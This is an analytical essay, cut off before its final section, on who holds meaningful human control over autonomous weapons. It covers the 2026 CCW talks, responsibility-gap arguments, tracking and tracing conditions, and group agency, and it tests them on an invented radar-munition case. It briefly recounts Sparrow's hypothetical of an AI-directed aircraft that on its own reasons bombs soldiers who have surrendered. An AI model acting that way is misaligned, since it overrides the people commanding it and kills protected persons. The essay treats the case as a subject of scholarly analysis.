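# Who Counts as the Controlling Agent in Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapons

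## What does it mean to control an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. Militaries have long relied on limited versions that shoot down incoming missiles and shells. Countries now develop and use weapons that choose from a wider range of targets, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Many governments and most campaign groups hold that such weapons must stay under meaningful human control, meaning that humans keep enough control over a weapon's use of force to be responsible for it.

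The phrase "meaningful human control" does not specify which humans must have control. A soldier releases the weapon and an officer plans the attack. Long before that, engineers at a company wrote the weapon's software, a ministry approved the weapon and a parliament paid for it. The controlling agent is the person or body whose reasons the weapon's behavior responds to and who can properly answer for what it does. Any of these people or bodies might qualify, or none of them might.

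### The weapon and its target profile

A target profile is the set of sensor features that the weapon treats as marking a target. For a munition that hunts radars, the profile might combine the pulse pattern of a radio emission with the outline of a vehicle in an infrared image. Software scores how closely the sensor readings match the profile, and the weapon attacks if the score passes a threshold that somebody set beforehand. The operator chooses a kind of object, an area and a period of time, but nobody chooses the particular vehicle that the weapon attacks.

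A strict threshold lets some real radars escape, while a loose one leads the weapon to attack things that merely resemble radars. The effect of a given error rate depends on where the weapon flies. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 200 civilian trucks pass under the sensors during a mission and that the software wrongly matches one truck in 10,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. If the threshold is loosened until the software wrongly matches one truck in 500, the chance rises to about 33 per cent, even though the operator, the area and the order have not changed. An operator who knows only the old rate will badly underestimate the risk of a false match.

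Some target profiles are much easier to understand than others. In *Increasing Complexity* (2023), the Dutch peace organisation PAX pointed out that older defensive systems have simple, fixed profiles, such as projectiles in the sky, so an operator can probably understand what might trigger them. The operator also sits next to the system, notices when the surroundings change and can switch it off. Weapons that move around and use artificial intelligence to recognise more complex targets weaken both safeguards.

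In its August 2026 *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose profile represents people, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It reasons that the status of other objects can change. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon strikes it, whereas a tank remains a military object. The restriction would remove this source of mistakes but do less about faulty recognition, because a profile written for a military radar can still match something else.

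With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches a video feed, picks out a target and fires. The aircraft may fly itself between points, but a human decides to attack a particular vehicle at a particular moment. An autonomous weapon may also have a human watching it who can stop it. Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator supervises it and can override it.

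Software that only recommends targets is a separate case, because a human still has to select and attack them. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of a computer vision system that draws its operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them. In a modern network, though, recommending can be hard to distinguish from selecting, and the definition that states adopted in September 2026 makes it harder.

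States negotiate on these weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In paragraph 25 of its 2026 report, the group described a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life and without intervention by a human operating the system. The international lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), objects that this is very broad. One sensor may capture the data, a program elsewhere may analyze them, and a third component may fire, with these roles shifting as circumstances change. One therefore cannot always determine in advance what counts as the weapon. A program that only recommends targets in one arrangement could be part of an autonomous weapon in another. This complicates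 the question of control, because the parts of such a network may belong to different units and run on different companies' software.

The Chair of the expert group, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put his own reading of paragraph 25 on record before its adoption. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last evening's session, he said that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He distinguished personnel who themselves determine a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, from personnel who name a category and leave the system to determine which objects within it to engage. On his reading, the system in the second case still counts as autonomous, so writing a target profile does not amount to selecting a target.

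### Where the demand for human control came from

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. It wanted such control over individual attacks, which is a stricter demand than control over a weapons programme or a campaign.

The fullest early account came three years later, in a briefing paper for a CCW meeting of experts. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016) derived the requirement from two premises. One is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The other is that a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that they should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control.

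The premise about the button is the more demanding of the two. Almost any military can avoid having a machine operate entirely alone by putting a human somewhere in the process. The button premise also requires that the human understand what pressing the button will do, so control depends partly on knowledge. Even without an autonomous weapon, an analyst fails this test by approving a computer's recommended targets every few seconds without understanding how the program chose them.

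Roff and Moyes did not try to fix a threshold. They treated the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept needed further definition, and they thought that the decision on where to draw the line would be political. What they did offer was a list of elements that strengthen human control over a technology:

- the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- its user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context;
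- a human acts while that information is still current, and someone or something can intervene in time;
- people are accountable to a certain standard.

A user alone can supply very little of what control requires. Predictability depends on the people who design and test the weapon and on those who limit where it may operate. Accurate information comes from the people who write the manuals and intelligence reports. Roff and Moyes therefore spread control over three periods: before hostilities, when people design, buy and train with the weapon; during attacks; and afterwards, when institutions hold people to account.

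They said that primary accountability for an attack may lie with the person or persons whose actions "most directly tie together the system", which sounds like the operator or the commander. But they added that accountability must also apply to the wider organisations that produce such systems, and they did not say how to divide it. Philosophers later restated meaningful human control as two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the weapon's behaviour responds to the relevant humans' moral reasons. Tracing means that some human both understands the system and can see that they will have to answer for it.

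### Responsible in which sense?

If the point of control is to keep somebody responsible, it matters which kind of responsibility is meant. A person is causally responsible for a death if something they did or failed to do helped cause it, so even a mechanic who did everything right can be causally responsible. A person is morally responsible if they deserve blame, which usually requires that they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might follow. Criminal responsibility requires a court to find, beyond reasonable doubt, that an individual committed or contributed to an offence with the required state of mind. A state is responsible under international law when conduct that the law attributes to it breaches one of its obligations. Civil liability obliges a person or company to pay for harm. One branch of it, product liability, depends on whether a defect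 in a product caused the harm, and in many legal systems it requires no proof of carelessness.

These tests often lead to different conclusions about the same event. A state may owe reparation for a strike in which no soldier committed a crime. A manufacturer may owe damages even if nobody on its staff deserves blame. An argument that nobody is responsible for what a machine did is therefore incomplete until it specifies the kind of responsibility.

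The best-known argument of that type comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who named it in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they know how it behaves and can control it. Matthias argued that machines that learn undermine this. A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical weights that no programmer wrote and nobody can simply read as rules. In reinforcement learning, a machine improves by trial and error, so one that keeps learning in use will sometimes make mistakes as part of how the method works. The maker then cannot predict the machine's conduct, even in principle, and it would be unjust to blame the maker for it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which it seems someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions. His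 argument covers machines in general, and both moral responsibility and legal liability.

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He started from the principle that fighting justly requires being able to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths. He then imagined an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The machine has its own reasons for the attack and has not malfunctioned, and Sparrow asked who could be blamed.

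Sparrow considered whether the designers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target. If the designers warned their customers that this might happen, the blame passes to whoever used the weapon anyway. The designers also have less control over what the machine does as it becomes more autonomous. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out, but Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the officer for a choice of target that the orders did not determine. The machine cannot suffer, so he could make no sense of punishing it. He concluded that using the weapon is wrong because it violates the principle that someone must be responsible. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control them fully but are too immature to bear full responsibility.

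The obvious reply to Sparrow is that a commander who releases a weapon knowing it is unpredictable has made a choice, and may be reckless. Commanders already answer for artillery that can miss. Sparrow anticipated this reply and accepted it for weapons that are merely unreliable. His argument applies only to a machine whose own choices come between the order and the killing. A munition that compares sensor readings with a profile is far from such a machine, so his conclusion does not extend to it without further argument. His argument also concerns blame, so even if it succeeds completely, a state may still be responsible under international law, because state responsibility does not generally depend on first finding a blameworthy individual.

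### What states have agreed

Diplomats began discussing the subject at informal CCW meetings of experts in 2014. The Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the parties agreed that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of weapons and force "must be retained", as quoted by Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The parties did not specify who holds this responsibility. The next Review Conference, in December 2021, produced an agreement to keep talking but no treaty negotiations, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021).

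In 2023 the parties gave the group the more definite task of formulating, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch Chair worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that more than 70 supported the work as such a basis a year later. Under the consensus rule, however, a few objectors can block a majority of any size.

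The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. To secure agreement, the Chair had removed a paragraph on manufacture and other matters the day before, as the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) session shows. He explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall", while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticized the final text for not fully reflecting the progress made, but still judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

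The report's term for the role of humans is "control and human judgment". The Turkish delegate used that phrase on the evening of the adoption, and the Chair used it the following week when he presented the report to the CCW parties, in a session the UN transcribed as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Earlier drafts put judgment first, as in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new order may be only a drafting choice, but it may also matter, because "human" could cover both nouns in the old phrase and on its face covers only "judgment" in the new one.

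The Chair said the purpose of this control was to comply with the international law that applies in armed conflict. This is narrower than the purpose campaigners give, which also includes ensuring that somebody can answer for the outcome, but the report does cover responsibility and accountability under separate provisions. The Armenian delegate was pleased that the 3 September draft kept a reference to a responsible human chain of command and control. This suggests that the military should exercise the control, though it leaves open which of the many people in a chain of command would do so.

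Three governments that joined the consensus also read the agreed words differently. Türkiye stated that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. It added that they do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia called human control important for compliance with IHL, but wanted to let each state decide the forms and methods of control. Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control, and warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law.

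The Seventh Review Conference took up the report in November 2026. According to the legal news service Jurist, the conference failed on 21 November to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to such negotiations. The conference instead instructed the expert group to elaborate an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is done. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", so the older phrase remains in use alongside the one in the report.

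### An invented case

The following case is invented. It is simple enough to test each candidate for controlling agent against the same facts.

A parliament funds a radar-hunting munition on condition of "human control". The manufacturer later issues a software update that loosens the matching threshold in the target profile. The defence ministry accepts the update based on the manufacturer's own test report, but the commander's briefing still lists the old error figures. Nineteen days after the update, a brigade releases one of the munitions to spend 40 minutes searching a 5-by-8-kilometre area for vehicles that match an air-defence radar. It hits a truck carrying a civilian weather radar and kills three people.

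This is an autonomous weapon on the Chair's reading of paragraph 25, because the brigade chose a class of vehicle and the munition's software selected the truck. The ICRC's proposed restriction would not have ruled out the mission, since an air-defence radar is military by nature. A human released the munition, so there was some human control over the use of force. It is much less clear whether the commander's control was meaningful, because they relied on error figures for software that the munition no longer ran.

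The case also differs from the ones Matthias and Sparrow had in mind because it doesn't depend on a machine that learns in use or has reasons of its own. People changed the munition's behaviour on a known date, and a proper test could have measured its new error rate before the brigade released it. If nobody is to blame for the three deaths, the explanation must lie in how the company, the ministry and the brigade divided the work and what they told each other.

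## Whose reasons must the weapon follow, and can an organisation have them?

The tracking and tracing conditions come from the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wanted an account of control that engineers could design for. Like Roff and Moyes, they thought that a human who presses a button without understanding the attack is not really in control. To work out what such a person lacks, they turned to an older debate about when people control their own actions well enough to be responsible for them.

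### Guidance control

They started from a theory of "guidance control" that the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. It is a compatibilist theory, which holds that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes in their brains and circumstances. Some philosophers think responsibility needs a special human power to act outside the chain of causes, which makes it hard to see how anyone could stay responsible for a decision they hand to a machine. Compatibilists judge responsibility by how the process behind an action works, so they can at least ask whether a process that includes a machine works in the right way.

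Fischer and Ravizza set two conditions. First, the process leading to the action, which they call the mechanism, must be moderately responsive to reasons. A reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something, such as a child standing in the road. A responsive mechanism recognises strong reasons in a wide range of situations and can bring the person to act on them. Suppose a man with severe agoraphobia sees somebody collapse in the street. He knows he should help and could do so safely, but the phobia keeps him indoors however strong his reasons for going out, so his mechanism does not meet the condition.

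The test concerns what the mechanism would do in other situations, whether or not the person could have brought those situations about. For example, a fuse that has never blown would still blow if the current got too high.

The second condition is that the mechanism must be the person's own. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are somebody else's. People own a mechanism only if they believe, with evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can meet this condition, because they know that the coin is random and that others will hold them responsible for the result.

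Fischer and Ravizza meant a mechanism inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon, its interfaces and the people who work with it as parts of a larger mechanism through which humans act. They draw support from philosophers who think that the mind extends into tools and surroundings. But unlike a mechanism inside one person's head, one that runs from a software company through a ministry to a brigade has no obvious owner.

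### The tracking condition

To adapt the first condition to machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person S knows a proposition P when four things are true:

1. P is true.
2. S believes P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

The last two conditions are subjunctive conditionals, statements about what would happen if things were otherwise. They rule out beliefs that are true by luck. Suppose a tennis fan leaves the room during a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The fan comes back, sees Federer serving for the match and switches off, sure that Federer has won. Play then resumes and Federer wins. The fan's belief is true and well grounded, but it fails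 the third condition because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

Machines can be right by luck in much the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did this very well, but researchers found that it was relying on the background. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

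The invented munition has a similar fault. It struck a truck carrying a weather radar, so it did not meet the condition that it hold fire when no air-defence radar is present. The looser matching threshold makes the munition better at meeting the fourth condition but worse at meeting the third. A test that counted only how many real radars the munition found would have made the update look like an improvement.

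To be under control, a weapon must track the facts that matter morally, such as whether civilians are present. It must also track the moral reasons of the relevant humans, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that this responsiveness must be demonstrable and verifiable, however many layers of software and equipment separate the humans from the effect. A weapon is not under control if it happens to do what its users want but no test shows that it would keep doing so when conditions change.

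No sensor is perfect, and the account does not require perfection. A system that works with probabilities can qualify if it is reliable enough, but the account leaves others to decide how much reliability a given purpose requires. Somebody has to decide what rate of false matches is acceptable, and that is a moral decision even if it is entered as a number in the weapon's settings file.

Changing where a machine works can improve tracking, as can better software. A self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists may still be under control on roads that keep cyclists in a separate lane. Similarly, a radar-hunting munition that cannot tell weather radars from military ones might be acceptable over open sea but unacceptable near a town. This is compatible with the philosopher Seumas Miller's conclusion that weapons that keep learning in use, though unpredictable, may still be morally acceptable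 under some restricted conditions.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons a weapon must follow, except that the agents must be human. A weapon need not always follow its operator's reasons if it sufficiently follows those of some other people in the chain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers as examples. A munition that will not fly over a hospital, whatever its operator orders, could therefore be under meaningful human control, because it follows the reasons of whoever wrote the restriction.

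They concede that people can disagree about whether a system meets the condition, because they can disagree about whose reasons are relevant. An engineer cannot settle that disagreement by testing the system. For a self-driving car, they think the traffic rules set by public authority should outrank a driver's private interpretation of them. They do not rank the reasons of an army, its ministry and its suppliers in this way.

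### The tracing condition

The second condition builds on the idea that responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of a crash, but still be responsible because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. Responsibility can also trace back to somebody else. If a stranger had drugged the driver's tea, the driver would be excused and the stranger would be to blame.

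Many people make the earlier choices in a complex machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose collision-avoidance system can steer the aircraft away from other planes. Before takeoff, the pilot has a duty to check, or have somebody else check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. If the pilot skips the check and the system then locks them into a collision, the pilot may be responsible for it. But the pilot must also rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and responsibility may trace back to one of them who failed in their own duty. The designers also have a duty to build the system so that users can check it without undue difficulty.

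The tracing condition requires that at least one human in the design history or use of the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same human must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects because of their role.

The words "in a position to" matter in the invented case because the commander did not know that the munition had new software, and so lacked the required understanding when they released it. Whether they were in a position to have that understanding depends on what they could have found out. If a version number on the casing and a call to the ministry would have revealed the change, the commander may qualify. If the ministry had the only copy of the manufacturer's test report and never mentioned it, the commander probably does not. An engineer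 at the company knew what the update did, but may have assumed that the army would answer for strikes. Nobody meets the condition if one person has the knowledge and another expects to take the blame.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to help prevent bad outcomes as well as identify who is to blame after an accident. This requires that there always be individuals along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent them, so a rule that simply makes commanders responsible does not satisfy them. Even under such a rule, a commander who has had too little training, or who has come to feel that the machine makes the decisions, may not see the weapon's acts as their own.

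Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that not every attack needs a human decision shortly beforehand, as some critics of autonomous weapons insist, because a person can control an outcome from far away and long in advance. But they also reject the suggestion that a military can keep any future weapon under control simply by following its present targeting procedures, because those procedures do not ensure that a commander understands the machine.

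The tracking and tracing conditions therefore require different kinds of agent. Any number of people can supply the reasons that a weapon tracks, and they may never meet one another. Tracing requires one individual who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it. A ministry's policy could shape everything a munition does even though no one in the ministry, the company or the brigade meets the tracing condition. A well-informed officer could also accept full responsibility for a weapon that mostly follows the manufacturer's choices. If the controlling agent must both supply the reasons and answer for the result, there may be no single person or body that does both.

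### Near and distant reasons

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later arranged the possible reasons by their distance from what the machine does. A proximal reason is close to the action and narrow in scope, such as a driver's intention to brake now. A distal reason is further back and broader, such as the plan to get home safely, a value or a law. One action can have several reasons at different distances. A driver turns right to leave the motorway, leaves the motorway to get home, and wants to get home to sleep before work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) has since applied this scale to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf.

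Distance on this scale is relative. Someone steering a vehicle on Mars from Earth may wait about 14 minutes for it to respond, but "turn away from that crater" is still the most proximal reason for the turn. A reason is also more distal if it consists of many simpler ones. For example, a plan to drive home consists of dozens of intentions to turn, brake and accelerate.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla was driving itself when a lorry crossed the road. The car was responsive to the driver's proximal intentions, because he had left the controls to it and it would have stopped if he had braked in time. It was not responsive to his more distal intention to arrive unharmed, because it neither detected the lorry nor pulled over when he failed to react to its warnings. Better automation could have made the car responsive to more of its driver's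 intentions, so more human intervention is not always the way to gain control.

When a drone pilot attacks a vehicle on the screen, the most proximal reason for the strike is the pilot's intention to hit that vehicle. Strikes by autonomous weapons lack this kind of reason, and in the invented case nobody intended to hit that particular truck. The nearest human reason was the brigade's intention to have the munition search 40 square kilometres for vehicles matching an air-defence radar. The manufacturer's choice of threshold, the ministry's approval and the parliament's condition were more distant. If humans control such a weapon at all, they do so through reasons less proximal than an intention to hit a particular target.

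The scale also helps identify who holds which reasons. Users typically supply proximal reasons, and governments supply distal ones through laws and regulations. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that a company, a society or a state could have meaningful control over a system. This goes beyond the 2018 account, whose examples were all people with particular jobs.

A system's design determines which reason it follows when reasons conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch one possible rule, under which the system responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. A munition built on this rule would obey a brigade's order to search an area unless a ministry restriction forbade it. This rule gives priority to the more distant authority. A different rule could give priority to the soldier, so whoever chooses the rule helps decide which agent is in control.

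Almost any behaviour can be made to fit a very distal reason. A strike on a weather radar might count as serving the state's aim of winning the war. If that were enough for tracking, the state would control everything its weapons did, including their mistakes. The subjunctive test helps guard against this. Suppose the ministry adopted a stricter policy on protecting civilian radars. The munition tracks that policy if its behaviour would change as a result, but not if the policy would stay in a document and the threshold would remain the same, even if the minister sincerely holds the policy.

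Baum and colleagues describe how to carry distal reasons into a machine. Before the system starts, the person in charge writes them down as purposes, limits on what it may do, considerations to weigh and conditions under which it must hand a decision back to a human. That person later reviews what happened and revises the document. In their example, an AI assistant handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students, because they ask at short notice. The leader cares about teaching and would object, but no single refusal shows the problem. A weapon could go wrong in the same way if each target match passes the threshold but a month of strikes shows that the munition keeps hitting civilian equipment.

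In 2021 the philosopher Steven Umbrello drew a related distinction between two levels of control over weapons. At the operational level, a military plans a mission, chooses targets and weapons, and sets limits on their use. At the design level, the people who build the weapon make it responsive to human reasons and keep its behaviour traceable to somebody who understands it. Umbrello argued that an account of control has to join the two. In the invented case the two levels did not match, because the brigade planned its mission for the munition described in its briefing, and the company had by then designed a different one.

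### Motives and good reasons

"Reason" can mean two things here. A motivating reason is a consideration that a person acts on, whether or not it is a good one. A normative reason counts for or against an action, whatever the person believes. A commander who mistakes a weather station for an air-defence site has a motivating reason to attack it, but the fact that it is a weather station is a normative reason not to.

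Herman Veluwenkamp, whose argument Baum and colleagues take up, holds that a weapon under meaningful human control must track normative reasons. His argument draws on the theory of guidance control. An addict who takes a drug acts on a motive, since they want the drug's effect and believe that taking it will produce that effect, but they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If acting on one's motives were enough for control, the addict would have control, and the theory could not explain why addiction can be an excuse.

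The two readings lead to different conclusions about one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own examples, in which a commander deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it follows the commander's reasons, however bad, and the commander knows what it does. They accept that control does not make an attack right. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon fails the tracking condition because its behaviour does not respond to the civilians it endangers. The commander is to blame on either reading. Requiring a weapon to follow its user's motives is closer to the ordinary sense of control, in which a murderer controls the knife. But an indiscriminate weapon could then meet the requirement as long as its user did not care about civilians, and it would be strange to ask states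 to adopt such a requirement.

Veluwenkamp then points to a drawback of his own reading. Many normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning they apply to everyone. If a strike would kill three bystanders, that is a reason against it for the engineer, the minister and the commander. An agent-relative reason refers to the person who has it, as when a mother has a reason to protect a child because the child is hers. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

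If reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot show who is in control. A munition that spares bystanders responds to a reason that the engineer, the minister and the commander all share, so its behaviour does not single out any of them. Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. One can deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting several major moral theories. One can return to motives, which always belong to a particular person, and give up the support of guidance control. Or one can stop using the tracking condition to assign responsibility and rely on the tracing condition instead, which he prefers.

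Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come with people's roles. The research leader in their example has a duty of confidentiality as a member of her institution and a duty to her students as their supervisor. Anybody might be able to share the ultimate grounds of these duties, but those grounds shape her assistant's instructions through positions that she holds and others do not. The assistant therefore tracks her reasons. They accept that their reply applies only when somebody holds such a role and the system follows that person's reasons.

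The reply relies on defined roles, and armed forces have many, but several of the duties attached to those roles require the same behaviour from a weapon. A commander must take precautions in an attack, a ministry official must examine a weapon before accepting it, and a supplier's engineer must report changes to the product. A munition that did not attack the weather radar would have served all three duties, so we cannot tell which one it is following by watching what it does or testing what it would do. For that we need to know who had which job and who actually set the threshold, and then we are using roles and history to do what tracking was supposed to do. Veluwenkamp's preferred solution therefore looks stronger for weapons with many contributors than for an assistant with one boss.

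### The target board's vote

Organisations have roles, as people do. A ministry has a duty to examine weapons, and it keeps that duty when its staff change. But having a duty is different from having one's own views and aims. If only the people in the ministry have reasons, it would be misleading to say that a weapon follows the ministry's reasons.

According to Christian List (2021), corporations, courts and states can act as goal-directed agents over and above their individual members. He developed this theory with Philip Pettit, most fully in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They count something as an agent if it represents how things are, has goals, and acts on the two together. The definition does not mention consciousness, so an organisation could meet it. The obvious objection is that an organisation's judgement only summarises what its members think. List and Pettit answer with a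 puzzle about voting.

Suppose a board of three officers must decide whether to approve an attack. They agree that it may go ahead only if the target is a military objective and the expected harm to civilians is proportionate, meaning not excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

| | Military objective? | Harm proportionate? | Approve the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | yes | yes | yes |
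| Officer B | yes | no | no |
| Officer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The board's majority decisions are inconsistent even though each officer's views are consistent. The board finds, by two votes to one, that the target is a military objective and that the harm is proportionate. By the same margin, it rejects the attack that those two findings would permit.

The board needs a procedure to resolve this conflict. It could vote only on the attack and reject it, but it could not give consistent grounds for doing so, because a majority disagrees with each possible ground. It could instead vote on the two questions and derive its decision from the answers, but it would then approve an attack that two of its three members oppose.

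Under the second procedure, the officers' opinions about the attack do not determine the board's decision. Suppose C changes his mind about both questions and now agrees with B that the target is a military objective but the harm would be excessive. A still favours the attack and B and C still oppose it, but a majority now finds the harm excessive, so the board rejects the attack. To predict the board's decision, one has to know how the officers answered both questions and which procedure combines their answers.

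The board might also ask a third question, whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. If each officer answers no to a different question, each question still gets two yes votes, so the board approves an attack that all three officers think is wrong.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. On connected questions like these, no rule can always produce complete and consistent judgements if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, gives each member equal weight and decides every question by the same method. A group that wants to stay consistent has to give up one of these conditions, for example by letting its answers to some questions determine its answers to others. It must also keep its decisions consistent with earlier ones, even when its present members would prefer something else. The judgements of such a group cannot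 be worked out from its members' opinions one question at a time, and List and Pettit consider this a good reason to treat the group as an agent.

The puzzle shows that a board's judgement can differ from its members', but not that the board feels anything or that the officers are blameless. They accepted the procedure, and an officer who thought the attack unlawful could have refused to pass the order on.

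It also doesn't support treating every collection of people as an agent. The board has a procedure that turns information into decisions, and so do a ministry's approval committee, a brigade's staff and a company's management. The parliament, the manufacturer, the ministry and the brigade in the invented case share no such procedure. They exchange money, contracts and documents, but nothing combines their views into a single judgement that the munition could track. The same is true of a country's armed forces and arms industry taken together, unless they have set up a body that actually decides for both.

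### Whether a group can take the blame

Even if a board or a ministry can have reasons, many people doubt that anyone can properly blame it. A ministry cannot feel guilt about three dead civilians. Nobody can imprison it, and if a court fines it, taxpayers who had nothing to do with the strike will pay. On this individualist view, calling an organisation guilty is either shorthand for saying that people in it are guilty or a way of excusing them.

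Defenders of collective responsibility reply to the point about guilt that an organisation can do what a guilty person does: recognise a wrong, try to repair it and behave differently afterwards. Through its own procedures, it can hold an inquiry, admit fault, pay compensation and change the rule that led to the death. On punishment, they reply that penalties on individuals also hurt bystanders. When a court imprisons a parent, the children suffer, but nobody concludes that the court has blamed the children. The reply about punishment is more convincing, because those who think that blame is partly about making a wrongdoer feel the wrong will not accept changed behaviour and repair as a substitute for that feeling.

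One argument for blaming groups is that the blame individuals deserve may not add up to the size of the wrong. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, points out that each person may have contributed little, worked under pressure from the system around them or understood only part of what was happening. The engineer, the official and the commander in the invented case could each have a partial excuse of this kind, so their combined blame might be too small for the deaths of three people.

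The political philosopher Isaac Taylor doubts that collective responsibility solves the problem. In *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy*, the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University, Taylor (2022) set out to test the claim that groups might be responsible for decisions made with AI when no individual is. In the article that followed, Taylor found the idea of limited use. Some models of collective responsibility do not fit the cases in question, and those that do would not remove the harms that people associate with having nobody responsible. If those harms include leaving victims' families without anyone to resent or forgive, an apology from a group may not help the families much.

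In a reply to Taylor, Nathan Wood (2024) argued that the search for a responsible group is seldom needed, because in almost all military cases one or more people are obviously responsible for deciding to deploy the weapon and for what follows. He is right that people decide to release autonomous weapons. But in the invented case, the commander who made that decision is easy to identify and may still have a good excuse, since the ministry had supplied the wrong figures.

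This dispute is about moral responsibility, not legal liability. The tracing condition gives a practical reason to require an individual rather than only an organisation, because nobody is in a position to stop the next strike unless some person has read the test report on the munition's new error rate and sees that strike as theirs to answer for. This holds even though a ministry might be said to know the error rate because the report is in its files, might publicly accept responsibility for every strike, and could later apologise and pay compensation.

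## Can a state be the controlling agent?

A ministry may file a test report giving a munition's error rate, and the brigade that has the munition may never see the report. If the state is the controlling agent, it has to answer for both the ministry and the brigade, because both are parts of it. It cannot excuse itself by pointing out that one knew the error rate and the other had the munition.

### The case for the state

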